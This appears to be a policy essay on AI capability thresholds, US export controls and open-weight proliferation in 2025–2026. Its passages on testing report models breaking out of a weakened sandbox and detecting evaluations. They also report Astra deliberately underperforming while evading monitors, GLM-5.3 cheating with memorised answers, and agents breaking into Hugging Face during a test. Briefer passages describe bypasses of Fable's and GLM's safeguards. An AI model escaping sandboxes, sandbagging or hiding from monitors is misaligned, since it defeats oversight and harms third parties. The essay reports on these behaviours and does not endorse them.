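Anthropic's main safeguard is to offer the model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. If a Fable user asks for help with most kinds of biology research, the weaker Opus 5 answers instead.

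OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", as quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

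On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public since June in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In exercises led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

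The safeguards required time and computing power. OpenAI isolated the systems on which it trained and tested Astra, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

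Developers also worry that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer follow or control it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reached one for AI research if it had sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, but the framework gave no figure for "substantially". Version 3.1, in force since April 2026, merges this danger with the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests, followed by a broader analysis and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the early warning for one hacking level, but Google judged that it had not reached that level. A model that reaches a critical capability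 level needs tighter security for its weights and a safety review before release. The reviewer at frontierrisk thinks the framework still relies too much on the company's internal judgment.

Anthropic does give a figure for AI research, which according to Zinner is a doubling of the pace at which AI improves, relative to the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly explain much of the increase. In August 2026 the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own numbers. This is 1.5% below the threshold, about as close as Nvidia's H20 chip came to its limit. A laboratory can measure the chip, but the acceleration depends on an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

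On 9 November Anthropic published a report stating that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, and that waiting for proof would mean acting after the research had sped up. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because the company redacted them. In response to reaching the threshold, the company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to look for security threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

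### Why the tests are hard to interpret

A valve measures 5 mm whoever holds the ruler, but a model's score depends on its tools, the number of attempts and the skill of the testers. Success in a test shows that the model has an ability, while failure doesn't show that it lacks it. Suppose a model fails on all 20 flaws in a set the size of OpenAI's. The highest true success rate, p, that would still produce this result 5% of the time is given by:

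(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

The answer is about 14%, which would be enough for an attacker with many targets. Testers may also fail to draw out the model's full capability. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. The 2026 biology exercise lasted 16 hours and its teams reported serious problems with the software around the model, whereas people planning a weapon would have months and could fix the software.

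Tests also saturate, meaning that models reach the top score and their scores no longer show which is more capable. According to hugobowne's *Overview*, Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking contests, was no longer useful by April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved every problem. ExploitBench remained useful until September. The table shows how quickly scores have risen on some other tests.

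| Test | Comparison model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 76% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025) |
| Attacking flaws in Firefox 147 | 15.2% (Opus 4.6) | 84% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Rediscovering 1,829 published flaws | 81.3% (Opus 5.5) | 89.6% (Mythos 5.2, November 2026) |

A threshold tied to a score on a particular test soon becomes meaningless, because scores on the harder tests that replace it are not comparable with the old ones. Developers therefore define their thresholds in words and have staff decide whether the evidence shows that a model has reached them. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

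Some models can also detect tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 more often produced text saying it might be under evaluation than earlier Claude models did. In the same round of testing, Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training may explain the fall. But if Mythos 5.2 detects tests more often, it could behave worse outside them than the 3.1% figure suggests.

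A model could hide an ability in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when researchers pushed it to, could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show whether Astra would do this on its own. An exporter can lie about a missile's range, but the missile can't deliberately underperform in a test.

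A model's abilities can also grow after the test, because a company or a customer can give it better software tools, or set several copies to work together, without any retraining. Unlike a 4 mm valve, which never becomes a 5 mm valve, a model below a capability threshold in January may be above it by June with the same weights. The capture-the-flag score of OpenAI's models nearly tripled in three months, and Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) links the rise in part to models that can work for longer on their own. But the higher score came from a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer working time.

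Testing for hacking ability can cause damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to better isolate its research systems.

The companies have responded to this uncertainty by acting before they are sure. OpenAI tightened security when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had. This is sensible for a developer, which loses some time if it is wrong. The same rule would be much harsher in export control, where officials can almost never rule out a capability and a mistaken finding could close foreign markets to a harmless product.

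### The classified threshold of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other security and science officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order sets no threshold for biology or AI research.

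Under the same section, a developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it can help choose. Under the order, this period ends when the first outside partners get the model. The public may get it later, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

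Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. That statement applies only to Section 3 and left the Commerce Department's powers under export control law unchanged. The department used those powers ten days later.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review. She points to the older control lists, which published encryption key lengths and computer speeds while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She also wants written reasons,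 a right of appeal and a fixed end to each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific law.

De Mooy accepts that some technical detail of the tests should stay secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, as OpenAI feared had happened by accident with ExploitBench. A realistic hacking test might also contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but they don't explain why the government should hide the kinds of ability that make a model covered. OpenAI, for example, publishes its definition of Critical without publishing the attacks that Astra built.

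Even a published definition would give developers less certainty than a key length does. An engineer can count 56 bits, but two engineers might disagree in good faith about whether a model can attack "many" hardened systems. De Mooy would therefore combine the secret tests with a public first screen, based for example on compute, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that neither "covered frontier model" nor "trusted partner" had a public definition. It criticised letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide who meets it. It suggested that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and take no money from AI developers, should assess the tests. It also suggested that the government's standards institute should publish criteria for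 trusted partners.

The arrangement was still voluntary at the start of December. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make testing mandatory and let regulators block a model's release or even its internal use, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model, originally planned for November, until January to improve its security and alignment work.

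### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the President signed the order. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable passed risky requests to a weaker model, and that the company set this safeguard cautiously, so it sometimes caught harmless requests. The safeguard triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and reach hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant to block.

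On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The letter cited two legal powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in BIS's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using such grounds against all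 foreigners worldwide.

The letter was also the first to treat an AI model itself, not just its weights or code, as controlled technology. It treated remote use as an export, although BIS had earlier advised that it was not, and the bill to give BIS the power to control remote use was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The letter covered foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, and that night it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

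The administration blamed the company. A senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic did not take the government's concerns seriously enough. Officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new order. According to the official, Anthropic claimed during the calls on 12 June that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Fox Business also reports that people in the White House and the Commerce and Treasury Departments felt the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler added that such a letter, unlike a licence decision, does not need formal approval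 from other departments.

People close to Anthropic gave Fox Business a different account. They said officials offered no details in the first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. They denied that there was a retreat, and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

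Outsiders can't determine who was reachable that Friday. Both sides could be right about the technical dispute, because a demonstration that finds only minor flaws shows only the minimum that a bypass makes possible. The letter contained no finding that would help to decide between them. The model's abilities didn't change between 9 and 12 June. The government had lost confidence in the safeguards around those abilities, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

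On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the criteria. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. With a published threshold, a rival developer could have at least roughly guessed the answer.

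On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government restored Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, because it knew who would be using it. On the same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which delayed the wider release by two weeks. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June after a review.

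A committee member asked Kessler in July what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After June, a developer that declines a voluntary review therefore has to consider that it might receive a letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional approach, in which BIS would identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List.

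### Defenders need the same ability as attackers

The 2013 control on intrusion software restricted security professionals as well as spyware makers, and AI models raise the same problem because they can help both attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 84% of trials, while Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has used successive Claude models to find and repair such flaws. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws.

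No capability threshold can deny an ability to attackers while leaving it available to defenders. If a company removes the ability or blocks it for everyone, defenders lose it too. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work on strengthening systems against attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fable blocks penetration testing.

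The developers have responded with vetted access, giving a model's full abilities only to users they have checked. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and shared it with a limited set of partners for defensive work. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. OpenAI has a similar programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic also lets business customers outside its programme use Mythos through a product that scans their code for flaws, which gives them many of the defensive benefits without open-ended access to the model.

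Better filters interfere less with legitimate users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. But filters and refusals still let some harmful requests through. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI therefore relies on separate monitoring to catch the rest.

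Vetted access works much like an end-use control, with the company acting as the licensing officer. Unlike a valve exporter, the company can watch how a customer uses the model and cut the customer off. But it also has a commercial interest in approving customers, and Reddie warns that such interests don't always match the public's. Someone could also get past the vetting by lying on an application or stealing an account.

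The government's own list raises the same concern about who gets access. De Mooy reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and that there were no published rules for joining them. She expects researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups to be left out because they have no standing to negotiate. Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these hospitals, banks and utilities have the staff to use such a model safely, so many will probably depend on a larger company that has passed the vetting.

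## Getting the same capability from an uncontrolled model, 2025 to 2026

Vetting a model's users protects the public only while the people it turns away can't get the same ability elsewhere. In 2025 and 2026, they could try to get it by downloading an open-weight model, training their own model on a controlled model's answers, or using the controlled model through someone else's account.

### How far open-weight models trail

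The best open-weight models of 2026 were between two and eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured and how. The longest estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. In April CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine sets of problems, treating the models like pupils who sit the same exam. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is:

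1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI found the values that best fitted all the results, and the American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, if V4 Pro solves a problem half the time, GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, solves it about 93% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method.

Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI has made estimates for several fields and lists them by date in *Open-weight models*. They include an average for general ability, in Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), and a figure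 for hacking, in Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and looks back to the first publicly available closed model that matched it.

| Published | Source | Field | Open-weight model | Gap in months |
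|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Average | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | Average since January | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | Several | 7 |
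| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Part of the disagreement comes from when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so a measurement on release day will be lower than an average over several months.

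Private test questions also tend to give longer gaps than public ones. DeepSeek's own results, on tests it had selected, put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained on. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public sets of contest mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100%, so these sets barely distinguish the two. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

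Models can also remember the answers to a test. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen this in closed models too, so tests built on public code are less reliable for both kinds of model, and the finding doesn't show that open-weight models in particular are overrated.

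A model can be close to the leaders in one field and far behind in another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the visible part of a website. A week later, the British and American governments' AI institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

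In a simulated attack on a small company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation did not raise any alarms, but on a real network the attacker might set one off long before the 22nd attempt.

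All these estimates compare models available outside the developer, so they miss any lead a company has in models it hasn't released. They also apply only to users with enough hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and need at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, which an attacker can rent. Open-weight models that fit on a single chip are much weaker, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the leading models within a year.

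It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in September that the gap was 4.4 months. It also estimated that the length of tasks open models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The other general estimates don't suggest that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026.

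### What publication makes permanent

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use the model, improve its filters, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 worldwide on the night it got the Commerce Department's letter, which nobody could do to GLM-5.3.

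Some developers don't try very hard to prevent misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was no better protected. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes both GLM models, but the UK and US institutes also met little resistance from the Chinese models they tested.

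The same permanence has benefits. A hospital or a government can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and the developer can't change the model or take it away. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off an attack.

American export law could do little about this even if the government wanted it to. The law mostly exempts published information, as the short-lived entry for model weights did, and the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that don't need US approval to publish them. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. Banning Ergo's publication would not have denied any capability to an attacker who could download Kimi instead.

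### How distillation transfers an ability

To distil a strong model (the teacher), a developer collects its answers to many questions and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. The student learns more if the teacher's reasoning is visible, because it can then imitate both the final answer and how the teacher breaks a problem into steps.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that this works well. It used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained a much smaller model on them. The smaller model scored 73% on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 80%. When DeepSeek instead tried to teach the same small model to reason by rewarding correct answers, without R1's examples, the model scored only 47%.

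This was lawful because DeepSeek owned the teacher model. American companies forbid customers to distil their models into competing ones, but in February 2026 three of them reported that it was happening anyway. Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning, but named no company.

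The three companies Anthropic named did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek said the web pages used to train its base model contained text generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included this text deliberately. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution because the evidence is in Anthropic's own account records.

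The reported volumes suggest that distillation helped some of these companies much more than others. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is far too little to replace ordinary training, but a lot for the later stage in which a model learns to reason or use tools. MiniMax's share was about 16 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment. DeepSeek's share was less than a fifth of the number in that experiment, so distillation is unlikely to explain much of the company's progress.

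*On Kimi K3* (thezvi, 2026) similarly argues that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's model but was far from the only factor. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model, and its general score was about in line with the trend in Chinese models. The title of The Decoder's article suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public Claude models block many hacking requests, and a student model can't copy answers that its teacher never gives. But this obstacle would be temporary, since GLM-5.3 did much better at hacking only a month later.

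Distillation is hard to control for the same reason that clusters of ordinary computers are. The answer to one programming question is harmless and needs no licence, and it takes millions of such answers to transfer an ability. Providers therefore limit how much each customer can ask, look for coordinated activity and show summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Some researchers propose altering answers slightly so that they stay useful to readers but are bad for training.

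Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested one such method on small models and school-level mathematics. In its original evaluation, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also cut the teacher's by 20%. They found that simple processing of the collected answers undid a significant part of the damage to the student, and that more flexible access to the teacher could reverse the conclusion about whether the defence worked. They warn that testing a defence only against an attacker who never adapts can make it seem safer than it is. Even without an adaptive attacker, the teacher's 20% loss of accuracy is a serious drawback, because honest customers would get worse answers in order to limit what a few dishonest ones learn.

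### Resold access and false identities

Someone who only wants to use a model doesn't need to copy it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, but a customer there can buy access from a reseller with accounts elsewhere. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the distillation campaigns had relied on such resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In April 2025, a US House committee reported that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts with American providers under aliases.

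Providers have responded by asking who their customers are. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. That September Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by entities based in countries where it doesn't sell, wherever those companies operate. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, also have difficulty knowing who their customers' customers are.

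Identity checks and logs let a model's provider track customers and cut them off in ways that customs checks do not allow. A customs officer sees a crate once, while the provider handles every request a customer makes. The provider's logs record both questions and answers, which is more than the inspectors of exported computers could learn in the 1990s. The provider can also link accounts that behave alike, close them all at once, and work out afterwards what a banned customer obtained.

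The distillation reports show why linking accounts matters. The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Checking one account at a time would have found little unusual.

But an identity document doesn't show who is using an account after it has been opened. A reseller with a real company and passport can pass the check and then sell access to anyone. Providers also find most misuse after it has begun, when the user already has answers. Close monitoring also has a drawback for lawful users, who may not want a company to keep a record of everything they ask.

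A resold account is usually worth less to an attacker than an open-weight model of similar ability, because the provider still applies its filters and may close the account at any time. The serious cases are accounts in the vetted programmes, which have fewer filters, and accounts that a rival uses to collect training data.

### An economic model of failing controls

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, presents a general model of how long controls on an AI capability can last. Each potential user compares the value of having the capability with the cost of getting it. That cost falls as hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more people and groups would gain from acquiring it. The authorities will tolerate only a limited number of them having it. As the number who would gain rises further above that limit, enforcement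 takes more work, and may eventually take more than the authorities can sustain.

A control can therefore weaken even if the government never changes it. In Sytsma's model, it fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can make the ability more expensive to acquire, for instance with export controls or rules on cloud access. They can also choose enforcement methods whose cost doesn't rise much as the number of people to watch increases. Sytsma concludes that such measures gain a limited amount of time and may not contain an ability permanently.

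A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, shows how the period depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the cost of an ability falls by a factor of r each year and a control multiplies it by k. The delay in years before the cost is back at its old level is:

ln k / ln r

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods alone cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a much wider range than other studies give.

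| Annual fall in cost | Delay if the control doubles the cost | Delay if it raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 6.7 months |

These delays apply to developers who have to train a model. For everyone else, the cost of getting the capability drops suddenly to almost nothing when one developer publishes its model's weights. Chip controls can therefore delay thousands of potential users only until the first capable company decides to publish, so the measured gap between closed and open-weight models is a reasonable estimate of the time available.

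Sytsma would spend that time on the other things people need to turn a capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For a biological weapon, they might include made-to-order DNA, which suppliers can screen. Hacking needs few physical supplies, so defenders mostly have to fix the flaws that hackers exploit.

### What defenders can do in three months and in eight

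Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in April 2026, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues treat that release as the point when an open-weight model reached a similar ability, about five months after their own model. Lee and Barry estimate a longer gap, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was still somewhat weaker. By either estimate, the partners had a head start of several months.

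Security researchers who find a flaw usually give the manufacturer about 90 days to repair it before they publish it. A three-month gap therefore covers one round of finding and repairing flaws, but leaves users almost no time to install the update. Eight months allows a second round and gives companies that test each update before installing it a chance to catch up.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws from the repairs and built working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A manufacturer with three months can reduce this danger by shortening the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it. This is feasible for browsers, which update themselves. Owners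 of hospital equipment or factory controllers may wait years for an update, so eight months would make little difference to most of them.

Replacing encryption takes even longer. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. They did not say which ones. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption at once. An earlier US plan had set 2035 as the target for federal systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) adds that the agencies expect criminals and hostile states to get similar abilities, and want to strengthen systems before they do. If open-weight models make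 the same discoveries in three to eight months, most of the move to newer encryption will be unfinished.

The period also gives a direct benefit only to people who have access to the stronger model. A rural bank without Mythos benefits when its suppliers repair their software, but it can't use those months to search its own systems with the best tool.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

By June 2026, Tom Uren considered restrictions on the strongest hacking models pointless. He argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that open-weight models had caught up and that organisations should simply prepare for attack. Open-weight models were in fact still behind in CAISI's tests that summer, where GLM-5.2, then the best of them for hacking, scored 21% on a set of exploit tasks on which Mythos Preview scored 57%. Uren's claim came much closer to being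 true when GLM-5.3 appeared two months later, but in that time the partners had repaired many of the flaws they had found.

Others fear that restrictions help foreign rivals. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, took Kimi K3 as proof that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. But the Chinese models owe much of their popularity to their far lower prices. Moonshot released K3 about two weeks after Washington lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and must have begun training it well before the restrictions began. Controls on American models therefore can't have caused K3, though a longer or less predictable restriction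 could still persuade foreign customers to choose a supplier that Washington can't cut off.

How much a pause would shrink the American lead depends on how much Chinese developers copy from American companies. Anthropic postponed training its next model by about two months. If every leading American company did the same and Chinese developers advanced entirely on their own, a three-month lead would shrink to one. If the Chinese developers relied entirely on distillation and published American ideas, they would slow down too, and the lead would stay at three months. The evidence on distillation points to something in between, so a general pause would probably cause the United States to lose part of its lead. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do with the pause. If the laboratories spent the two months improving security, their model weights would be harder to steal, and such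 a theft would end the lead at once.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues for acting early because some losses are permanent, and examines what could stop governments from restraining AI later if they decided they had to. The paper's plan would ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes the threshold ineffective, and let other countries verify these measures. The plan targets training because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

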